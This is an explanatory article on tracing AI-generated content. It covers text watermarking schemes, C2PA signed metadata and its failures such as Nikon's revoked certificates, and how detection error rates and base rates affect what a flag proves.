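# Which AI outputs can be traced to a source and which cannot

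## What it means to trace an AI output

Tracing an AI output means finding out where a piece of text, an image, a video or a recording came from when AI may have made or altered it. The evidence of where it came from and how it changed is called its provenance. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required AI companies that serve its market to mark what their systems generate, according to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, explains how it complies.

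People who ask where something came from may want to know whether a machine made it, which company's model was used, which person was behind it, or whether what it says or shows is false. Detection means working out whether AI made or altered an item, without naming a source. Attribution means naming the source, which may be a company, a model or a person. Debunking means showing the public that content is false or misrepresented, and a fact-checker can often do that without learning who made it.

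### Why one answer leaves the others open

In July 2026 a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread across X and Reddit. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reported that a detection tool had found a SynthID watermark in the picture, a sign that it was made with tools from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content that a matching detector can read. SynthID comes from Google DeepMind, but OpenAI has added it to its own images since May 2026 (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), so the watermark's name alone does not identify the company whose tool made an image.

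Payne's check therefore traces the picture to a machine and a company, but not to a person. An X account posted the picture on July 7, and the watermark doesn't show whether the account's owner generated it or only passed it on. The watermark also doesn't show what was true about McConnell. He did go into hospital on June 14, and eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* attributes much of the picture's credibility to that. The same watermarked image could appear beside an accurate report of his stay, labelled as an illustration, and nothing on the page would be false.

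A few days later, the opposite confusion arose. After a photograph of McConnell in a rehabilitation facility came out on July 12, X users claimed it was either AI-generated or left over from his 2023 hospital stay. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, had to check the two claims separately. Forensic experts found no evidence of AI generation, but this did not show when the photograph was taken, since an old photograph would also lack AI traces. To check the date, McCullough searched online for earlier copies and found none.

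A video from April 2026, supposedly of Donald Trump at Walter Reed hospital, shows the same gap between origin and truth. As the aggregator Ground News summarised the coverage, Google's Gemini detected a SynthID watermark in the clip. That is good evidence about the clip and no evidence at all about the president's health. For that, reporters had a White House official who called the video fake, and a calendar on which Trump signed executive orders on April 20 and gave a phone interview on April 21. (The interview is weaker support than it looks, since a patient can use a phone.)

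It can be hard to establish even whether a machine wrote a text. In January 2026 a supposed software engineer posted on Reddit that a food delivery company was rigging its app against customers, and the post drew nearly 90,000 upvotes. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes a test in which The Verge ran the 586-word post through eight tools. Five rated it likely AI, two rated it human, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive. Even if the five were right, a real engineer with a true grievance might have asked a chatbot to write the post, if only to disguise a recognisable style. The proof of employment that the poster sent to reporters damaged the story more. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes the supporting evidence as AI-generated, and a forged badge undermines the poster's credibility in a way that machine-written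 prose does not.

Suppose an employee receives a voicemail in which the chief executive orders an urgent payment, and uploads it to OpenAI's public checking tool. If the tool finds nothing, the voice may still be a clone. OpenAI explains on its help page that the tool is not designed to detect other companies' output, and that it can miss OpenAI's own audio when a clip is too short or has been heavily altered. If the tool does find a mark, the speaker could be a patient who has lost her voice and uses a synthetic one to say something true in her own words.

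Machine authorship is a matter of degree. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that if a press office drafts a release by hand and has Claude clean it up or translate it, the document could end up with an AI mark. Translation is the clearest case, because Claude chooses every word even though a person supplied all the content. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

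### Evidence in the file and outside it

The examples relied on different kinds of evidence, some of which the maker adds on purpose, such as watermarks and signed metadata. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note attached to a file that states the file's origin and edits, and the main standard for it is C2PA. OpenAI puts both watermarks and signed metadata on its images because they fail in different ways. A screenshot can strip the metadata and leave the watermark, but the watermark carries less information. Checking for a watermark is a narrower task than judging whether a text sounds artificial. Fortune (2025) describes it as a shift from detection to verification, in which a tool uses a secret key from the AI vendor to test whether the text is consistent with that vendor's mark.

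A forensic trace is a statistical regularity that a generator unintentionally leaves in its outputs. *Passive Deepfake Detection Across Multi-modalities* (Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for finding such traces in finished images, video and audio without knowing how they were made. Some of these methods look for patterns that come from a generator's design and training, while others look for physical inconsistencies, such as mismatched reflections in a subject's two eyes. Text can contain traces too. Anthropic mentions that AI models use the word "quietly" far more than one would expect, and detection companies can use patterns like this without access to a secret key.

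A person may also like the word "quietly", so its use can cause a false alarm. To trigger a watermark detector by accident, a person would have to match, over a whole passage, a pattern of choices that depends on a secret key. The United Nations University (UNU) argues on similar grounds that false positives on human writing are less likely than intuition suggests, because watermarked texts are only a small part of what a model could plausibly produce.

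Other evidence lies outside the file, such as the calendar in the Trump case, the search for earlier copies in McConnell's, and the account records of the company whose model someone used. Anthropic's text watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat, and OpenAI's checker does not identify who created a file, so identifying a person requires evidence beyond the mark.

### Tokens and entropy

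How much evidence a text can hold depends on how it was written. A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of an English word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one, usually with some randomness. A text watermark uses a secret key to control that randomness.

It follows that the watermark needs choices to work on. After "The weather today was cold and", to use Anthropic's example, either "overcast" or "grey" will do, and the choice between them can carry a little of the hidden signal. After "2 + 2 =" there is normally one acceptable continuation and so nothing to steer. Entropy is the measure of this freedom. *A Trustworthy Watermarking Framework for LLM-Generated Food Safety Content* (2026) gives the standard formula for a single step:

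H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of candidate token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit. If one token has a 99% chance and the other 1%, entropy is about 0.08 bits, and if one token is certain, entropy is zero. A hundred steps with even odds therefore total 100 bits of entropy, and a hundred steps with 99-to-1 odds total about 8.

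The scheme in the food safety paper leaves a token unmarked whenever entropy falls below a set threshold, to avoid spoiling key terms and fixed expressions. Low entropy also limits other watermarks. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *TTMark* that next-token entropy "fundamentally constrained" detection in earlier watermarks that preserve the model's output probabilities. Their own method tries to ease this limit by marking pairs of neighbouring tokens together. A long, loosely worded essay therefore has room for a much stronger signal than a short proof or a block of code. If Claude corrects only the grammar of someone's letter, only the corrections can carry the signal, and there may be too few of them to detect it.

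### Error rates and the base rate

Because the signal is statistical, a detector normally produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. The detection rate is the share of marked or AI-made items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked or human-made items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) uses the false negative rate instead of the detection rate. This is the share of AI text that the detector misses, so a false negative rate of 20% means a detection rate of 80%.

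A detector's false positive rate and miss rate both depend on the kind of text it is given. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three commercial text detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, but 16 of those were fiction, so its false positive rate was 10% for fiction and about 1% for blogs and scientific writing. All three detectors caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a plain prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% when the models imitated a particular author. Finding no errors in 495 independent trials is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, and Epoch's passages were not fully independent.

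How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of AI-written items among those checked. Suppose a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate is run on 1,000 essays. These rates are realistic. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports roughly the same rates for OpenAI's text watermark on psychology passages of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and a 95% detection rate at twice that length.

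| AI-written essays among the 1,000 | Caught | Missed | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 9 | about 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 10 | about 45% |

If 100 essays are AI-written, the detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, which is 9 people. If only 10 are AI-written, it catches 8 and wrongly flags 1% of 990, about 10 people. The detector has not changed, yet a flagged student in the second group is more likely innocent than guilty. In a group where nobody used AI it would still flag about 10 essays, all of them wrongly. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of correct flags is

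b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A company can measure d and f in its own tests, but a teacher seldom knows b, the share of students who used AI. Without some estimate of b, the teacher cannot turn a flag into a probability of guilt, and has to rely on other evidence about the particular essay, such as drafts or an interview with the student.

### Why a missing mark is weaker evidence

On these same figures, a flag is stronger evidence of AI authorship than a clean result is of human authorship. The detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of human ones, so a flag is 80 times as likely if the essay is AI-written. Forensic scientists call this figure a likelihood ratio. A clean result occurs for 99% of human essays and 20% of AI-written ones, so it is only about five times as likely if the essay is human-written.

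Even that is generous for a watermark detector, because it assumes that every AI-written essay came from a model whose watermark the detector can read. Suppose half of them came from other companies' models or from an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it with watermarking turned off. The detector then catches about 40% of the AI-written essays. A flag still favours AI by about 40 to one, but a clean result favours a human by less than two to one. Editing also lowers the detection rate. At the 17% rate in Rijo's headline, a flag favours AI by 17 to one, while a clean result favours a human by only about 1.2 to one, which is almost no evidence.

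Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" because Claude may only have proofread or converted someone else's work, and people may have changed the text afterwards. Still, a positive result means that a marked model handled the content, someone forged the mark, or the detector raised a rare false alarm. A negative result can have many ordinary causes. The model may predate marking, the passage may be too short, a translator may have replaced every word, or a platform may have stripped the metadata on upload. This is why OpenAI's public checker gives no definite conclusion when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark in an image.

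## Signed metadata attached to files

Signed metadata can record which camera or AI system made a file, when it was made, and what edits followed. The C2PA standard is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body of more than 300 organisations and individuals whose leading members include Google, Microsoft and Meta. C2PA calls the signed metadata a Content Credential or, in its technical documents, a manifest.

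### How a file gets its record

In an example from the C2PA specification, someone takes a photograph with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short string that changes if any byte of the file changes. It also writes a set of statements, called assertions, which might cover the camera model and the location. Every manifest needs at least two assertions: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the hash that ties the manifest to the file.

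The camera then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key that nobody else should be able to use. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who holds the key, and embeds the package in the JPEG.

Software called a validator checks the file. It recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It tests the signature against the public key in the certificate, then checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to check websites, but C2PA (2025) says it keeps its own list so that only trusted parties can issue credentials for media.

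An AI generator follows the same steps using its company's key. If someone later edits the file in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient". Ingredients can also include a clip inside a longer video or the prompt a user gave an AI system.

### What a valid signature proves

When all the checks pass, the holder of the signing key vouched for these statements about these bytes, and neither the statements nor the bytes have changed since. The signature doesn't show that the scene was real or that the signer knew the truth about it. Suppose a newspaper signs a freelancer's photograph without knowing it was staged. The signature is valid, but the picture still deceives readers. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, concludes that trust in the content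 depends on how far one trusts the signer. C2PA likewise disclaims any judgement about whether provenance data is "true".

A signature may not cover the whole file, because the standard lets a signer leave parts out of the hash. One reason is to let a photographer delete the location later for privacy. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis of C2PA, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores GPS data in one of these unprotected parts. They changed the location in a signed photo, and a validator displayed the false location without detecting the change.

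A record can also mislead even when every statement in it is correct. Someone could take a genuine photograph of a protest, use an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky, and post the result. The manifest would correctly list an AI edit, but viewers who saw only an "AI" label might dismiss the whole scene. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for tricks that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. They suggest that verification sites show where in the picture the edits are.

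### How files lose their records

Some ways of saving a file produce a copy without its manifest, as taking a screenshot does. The Decoder found that when it right-clicked a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and chose "Save as", the copy had no credentials, but copies made with Sora's own download button kept them.

Social platforms have a technical reason for dropping manifests. They usually resize or compress uploads, which changes the bytes even if the picture looks the same. The old hash no longer matches the file, so the original manifest would fail validation. To preserve the history, the platform would have to sign a new manifest declaring the change it made.

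For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that its credentials named OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a disclosure, a note about "altered or synthetic content" that viewers had to click through to find. The test used only one clip, but the consistent result leaves little doubt that removing credentials was normal practice at the time. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of these platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

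A platform can also read the credentials on upload, show users an AI label, and then delete the credentials, so the share of AI posts that get a label has to be measured separately from whether files keep their credentials. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has audited that share twice. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

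Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Some of the misses come from technical mismatches. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, noted that Meta AI marked its images with an older kind of tag. Instagram recognised the tag on some images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Google and OpenAI both wrote C2PA manifests, yet Pinterest detected only OpenAI's. Engineers could fix these mismatches fairly quickly. But the audits used files from large companies' tools, with no attempt to hide their origin, so the results probably overstate how often platforms label fakes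 meant to deceive.

C2PA can recover lost manifests through what it calls durable credentials. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and puts a matching identifier into the picture as a watermark. If a platform strips the manifest from the file, a validator can read the watermark and fetch the copy. If there is no watermark, the validator can search by fingerprint, a description computed from the content. Fingerprints also match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. Young and colleagues consider a secure manifest linked to a watermark the most promising route to reliable results. It works only if someone runs the repository and nobody has removed or forged the watermark.

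### Pasted text and telephone calls

Signed metadata needs a file that can hold a manifest. Common image, video and audio formats can, as can PDFs and Office documents. When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email, only the words are copied, not a file. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, from January 2026, includes a method for embedding a manifest in plain text, but retyping the passage still loses the manifest, and if anyone changes a word, the text no longer matches the hash.

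AI companies therefore have to mark text in some other way. The French AI company Mistral announced its marking system on December 2, 2026, in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. The announcement describes a watermark in the text itself and C2PA signatures for file types that support metadata.

A telephone call gives the listener no file to which signed metadata could be attached. A voicemail system could sign the recordings it makes, but the signature would show only that the system recorded the sound. A message in a chief executive's cloned voice would get a valid signature, just as a real message would.

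### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon's Z6III showed how signing at the moment of capture can fail. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that let the camera sign photographs, a service intended mainly for news organisations and creators who need to be trusted. Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found that in multiple-exposure mode the camera would sign image data it had not captured. His first signed fake was a photo of a screenshot. As he describes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, he then got the camera to sign a picture of a pug flying a passenger jet, which he had made with Google's Gemini. He transferred this image digitally instead of photographing a screen, and an online validator accepted it. He did not need to steal a key or break any cryptography, because the camera signed the data that its own software passed along.

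Nikon suspended the service and told customers it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. This also made the credentials on genuine pictures worthless, and it didn't fully stop the fakes. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that owners with a certificate already on the camera could keep signing as long as they didn't synchronise it with Nikon's cloud. The available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed it.

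Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation itself to November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's validator still reported the signature on a Nikon-signed AI image as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, because looking up a certificate online can reveal what someone is viewing. The analysts reply that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids them. The Nikon case supports the critics here, because Nikon reacted within weeks and neither validator reported the revocation even months later.

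The same analysts also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and no validator flagged the change. They cite an image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA's white paper suggests dealing with certificate expiry by adding a trusted timestamp, but someone has to add it before the certificate expires.

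Phones are open to a different attack, because whoever controls the operating system can make the phone's secure chip sign anything without extracting the signing key. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, used this method to produce an AI image that validated as an unedited Pixel photograph, even though Google's Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA's certification programme currently defines. He also uploaded a synthetic video that YouTube described as "captured with a camera", until Google removed the notice. In this case, reading the metadata and showing it to users did harm. Buchanan expects governments and phone-forensics companies to keep private stocks of such exploits, and their forgeries would be among those that matter most.

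### Signing at the sensor

Even a camera that signs its photos correctly can photograph a screen. The signature would be accurate, since the camera did capture those pixels at that time, but the scene on the screen might never have happened.

Apple's Reference Image, which the company introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, closes some of the other gaps. It does not use C2PA. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA devices sign too late, after the image has passed through software that an attacker may control. In Apple's design, the sensor signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them. The phone also collects a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes on average. It attaches the latest token to each picture and requests another afterwards, so the photograph must have been taken between the two. Apple's servers later turn the raw data into a viewable image and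 sign the result. If someone compromises a sensor, Apple can revoke that sensor's images without exposing the photographer.

This should stop attacks like Horshack's and Buchanan's, but perhaps not photographing a screen. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, notes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for pictures of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem.

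### Proving what is real

WITNESS has argued for signed capture since long before today's image generators. About fifteen years ago, its staff kept encountering claims that real footage from Syria and elsewhere was fake, and they began building tools to show that a recording was genuine. The strongest reason for this approach is that photographers who want to be believed have good reason to sign their work, while marking fakes depends on the cooperation of forgers, who can choose an open-weight model that adds no marks.

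X users dismissed a photograph of Mitch McConnell in a rehabilitation facility as either AI-generated or years old. A Reference Image would have been good evidence against both claims, because it ties the picture to a real sensor and a narrow period of time. A skeptic could still have said that the camera was pointed at an old picture.

Very few cameras sign the files they produce. Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations. It supported two camera models and started in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Apple's version works on the main camera of two expensive phones. It is off by default, so a bystander who films something unexpected will seldom have switched it on, and 9to5Mac points out that photos taken in the normal mode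 cannot be authenticated later.

While so few files are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a file is fake. Suppose 2% of genuine photographs carry a valid camera signature and no fakes do. A fake is then only 1.02 times as likely as a genuine photograph to be unsigned, because 98% of genuine ones are unsigned too. If 95% of genuine photographs were signed, a fake would be 20 times as likely to be unsigned. Wide adoption would make signatures more useful, but it would also cast suspicion on honest people who don't have them. Young and colleagues already want the industry to work on ways to keep authentic but unsigned media from being discredited.

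Some of those people will have good reasons not to sign. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name and email address when she installed it, so the signed metadata could identify her. Apple avoids this risk by putting the same signature on every Reference Image, so an outsider cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone.

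## Watermarks in text

Retyping a chatbot's paragraph removes any signed metadata but not a text watermark, because the watermark is in the choice of words. A secret key influences that choice while the model writes.

The key is used in a pseudorandom function, which produces numbers that look random but are always the same for the same inputs. The inputs are usually the key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next token. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes a version for vLLM, a program for running language models, that uses the last four tokens by default. Those tokens and the chosen one appear in the finished text, so the detector can recompute the numbers without knowing the prompt.

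### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known early method in 2023. At each step, the generator uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of green against red by e^δ.

The watermark affects word choice much less when one word is already almost certain. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, only "grey" is green, and δ is 2. The odds of "grey" rise from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, which raises its probability to 88%. After "2 + 2 =", the model might give "4" a probability of 99.99%. Even if "4" is red and everything else is green, that probability only falls to 99.93%.

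To detect the mark, one counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, about half of a human text will be green by accident. For T tokens, of which G are green, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 200-token passage of unmarked text contains 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 120 has a z-score of 2.8, which unmarked text would reach about three times in a thousand.

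The drawback is that the method changes what the model writes. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* points out that making green tokens more likely biases the text, and a larger δ strengthens both the signal and the bias.

### Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already proposed a way to avoid the bias. His scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the random draw. For each candidate token v, the pseudorandom function gives a number R_v between 0 and 1. If the model's probability for v is p_v, the generator picks the token with the largest value of

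R_v^(1/p_v)

Suppose the key gives "grey" 0.9 and "overcast" 0.6. If each word has a probability of 50%, the exponent is 2 for both, and "grey" is chosen because its value is 0.81 and that of "overcast" is 0.36. If "overcast" has a probability of 99% and "grey" 1%, the exponent for "grey" is 100. Its value drops to about 0.00003, and "overcast" is chosen with a value of about 0.6. The key can therefore determine the choice when the probabilities are close, but seldom when one word is much more likely.

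*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the rule as a race, which helps show why it preserves the probabilities. Each candidate runs a lane of length −ln R_v at speed p_v, and the first to finish becomes the next token. If R_v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the finishing time follows an exponential distribution with rate p_v. When such times are independent, the chance that a given one is shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are probabilities that add up to 1, so candidate v wins with probability exactly p_v. Rialland and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives "table" 18%, "mat" 57% and "chair" 25%. Over 20,000 draws, the words came up in nearly those proportions.

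The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and gives it the score

s = −ln(1 − R)

In unmarked text, R is unrelated to the chosen word, and the score averages 1 per token. The total over n tokens averages n, with a standard deviation of √n. In marked text, the chosen words tend to have high values of R, so the total is higher.

How much higher the score is depends on how many likely words there were to choose from. The chosen word's score averages 1.5 when two words are equally likely and about 2.9 when ten are, but only 1.05 when the odds between two words are 99 to 1. Two hundred choices between two equally likely words would therefore total about 300, while unmarked text averages 200 with a standard deviation of 14. Two hundred choices at 99 to 1 would total about 210, which unmarked text often reaches by chance.

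### The SynthID-Text tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text picks words by a knockout tournament. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* gives an example with four candidate words to follow "The weather today is cold and". The watermark key gives each word three random bits, one for each round.

| Word | Model's probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
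| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sampler draws eight words according to the model's probabilities, so likely words can appear several times. In each match, a word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and the sampler breaks ties at random. In Raschka's run, "cloudy", "overcast" and two copies of "grey" win in the first round. "Grey" and "overcast" reach the final, where "grey" wins because its third bit is 1.

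The detector recomputes the bits for every word in a text and averages them. About half the bits are 1s in unmarked text. The share is higher in watermarked text, because a word with more 1s is more likely to win the tournament. Raschka says the reason for using a tournament is that detection takes little compute, since the detector doesn't have to run the language model again. Gumbel-max has the same advantage.

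Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends 20 to 30 rounds instead of three. A literal tournament with 30 rounds would need over a billion places, so the software calculates the resulting probabilities directly.

The tournament also preserves the model's probabilities on average across random keys. Two different words in a match are equally likely to have the better bit, so the match is a fair coin toss between two draws from the model, and the winner has the same distribution as either draw. If the model is certain of the next word, that word fills every place in the tournament and wins whatever its bits are, so it adds no watermark signal.

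Google served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic to test whether users noticed any difference. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that the evaluation covered nearly 20 million responses. According to Anthropic, which adopted a version of the method for Claude, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't see a drop in quality in single answers, but the evaluation did not test what happens when someone asks the same question many times.

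### Why repeated prompts cause trouble

Gumbel-max preserves the model's probabilities across many keys or contexts. With one key and one context, the numbers used to choose the next word are fixed, so the choice is too. If the model gives "mat" a 57% probability, an ordinary sampler picks it in about 57 of 100 repeated attempts, while plain Gumbel-max picks it every time or never. The next step then starts from the same words, so the whole answer repeats. A user who resends a prompt to get another baby name would get the same one.

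SynthID-Text draws new candidate words for each tournament, so its answers can vary. But the same words have the favourable bits each time, which reduces the variety, and each extra round reduces it further.

Repetition inside a document causes a related problem. Code often repeats the same run of tokens, and reusing the same keyed numbers each time would distort the text as a whole, even if each step looked fair on its own. One remedy is to switch to ordinary random sampling whenever a run recurs. Detectors also score each repeated combination only once, because counting the same coincidence repeatedly would exaggerate the evidence.

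To restore variety, a company has to give the key less control over the text. Meta's first TextSeal system picked one of two keys at random for each token. The detector has no record of which key was used, so it averages the scores from both. This halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so detection takes about twice as many tokens. In TextSeal2, Sander and colleagues avoid this loss by blending the two keys into one and adding some fresh randomness.

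Mistral uses several sets of keys, called keyrings, and secretly picks one for each request, so two people who enter the same prompt can get different answers. Each answer still carries a full-strength mark. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, adds up the weighted scores of the tokens and uses a formula to calculate how likely unmarked text would be to reach that total.

OpenAI's textGrain limits the key's influence with an "entropy budget". At each step it divides the vocabulary into blocks. The key fills a table with random values, one row per block, and picks a column. Blocks with high values in that column become more likely, but averaged over all the columns, every block keeps its original probability. A setting, β, caps the fraction of the token's entropy that the key may use, and fresh randomness supplies the rest, so there is no watermark at β = 0. Sander and colleagues prove that a watermark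 that preserves probabilities in this way cannot gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes, so any scheme that keeps more variety has a lower maximum signal.

### Detection rates in 2026

Companies ran nearly all the published tests of these systems themselves, and they used different texts and error targets.

| System | Who tested it | Length in tokens | False positive target | Detection rate |
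|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | OpenAI | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| textGrain | Meta | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| SynthID-Text | Meta | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| TextSeal2 | Meta | 200 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Keyrings with TextOrca | Mistral | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |

The OpenAI figures Rijo reports are for psychology passages, and detection was "substantially lower" on mathematics. Meta had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, answer questions from the ELI5 collection, and set every watermark so that the answers were equally varied. Mistral also matched variety when it compared the systems. Anthropic gives no detection rates in its explanation of Claude's watermark.

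OpenAI said its own system, textGrain, matched or beat the other methods it had tried. Meta ranked its own TextSeal2 first, and Mistral ranked its own Keyrings first. The difference between 89% and 91% in Meta's test is smaller than the margin of error, so it gives no reason to prefer any of the three systems.

The way a company serves its model can matter more. Many services save time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model accepts or replaces them. In Meta's experiments, about a third of the tokens were replacements, which older methods left unmarked or marked with a different key. Detection fell from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text and from 89% to 67% for textGrain, but only from 91% to 89% for TextSeal2. TextGrain's own recipe for speculative decoding reached 84% but generated 5% fewer tokens per round. Meta had designed TextSeal2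 to solve this problem, but the size of the drop shows that a detection rate measured without speculative decoding may not hold for a live service.

A university test reported in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher detection rates on longer passages. At a 1% target, the researchers detected 99.8% of 1,000-token passages with a green-list mark, 98.6% with Gumbel-max and 99.9% with their own reconstruction of textGrain.

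### How length changes the result

An illustrative calculation shows why length matters so much. If every token adds the same average signal and the total score follows a normal distribution, the signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random noise grows with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of tokens therefore doubles the signal relative to the noise.

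A 1% false positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for unmarked text. For 80% of marked passages to pass it, their average score must be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or 3.17 above the unmarked average. If that is the figure for 200 tokens, the figures for other lengths can be calculated from it.

| Tokens | Average signal, in standard deviations | Passages detected |
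|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.58 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 47% |
| 200 | 3.17 | 80% |
| 400 | 4.48 | 98% |

OpenAI reported 95% detection at 400 tokens, not 98%, probably because some passages allow more choices of wording than others. A discussion of childhood memories allows many, while a list of diagnostic criteria allows so few that its signal is still weak when its length doubles. As a hypothetical example, if half the passages allow enough choices for the detector to catch practically all of them at both lengths, and detection in the other half rises from 59% to 90%, the overall rates are the reported 80% and 95%. A high average rate can therefore hide a group of texts that remain hard to detect.

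By the same calculation, OpenAI's 80% at 200 tokens would have been about 53% if it had used Meta's stricter target of 0.1%. Meta measured 89% for textGrain at that target and length. This gap between two tests of the same method is far larger than the gap between different methods in Meta's test, so differences in the model, subject and settings probably explain most of it.

### What editing does to the signal

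Rijo reports that detection of textGrain's watermark falls to 17% after a quarter of the words change. These edits remove much more than a quarter of the mark because each token's number depends on the tokens before it. textGrain and SynthID-Text both use a window of four preceding tokens, so the detector can recompute the right number only if the token and the four before it are all unchanged. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that all five are unchanged is 0.75^5, or about 24%.

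Under the same normal approximation, detection would fall to about 6% for 200 tokens and 10% for 400. OpenAI's 17% is somewhat higher, perhaps because real edits tend to cluster. Two adjacent changes spoil many of the same windows, so they damage the watermark less than two changes far apart.

A shorter window would make the watermark more resistant to editing. If each number depended on only one preceding token, 56% of the positions would survive the same edit. But a short window also makes contexts repeat more often, and Dao and colleagues found that this leads to more false positives with some keys.

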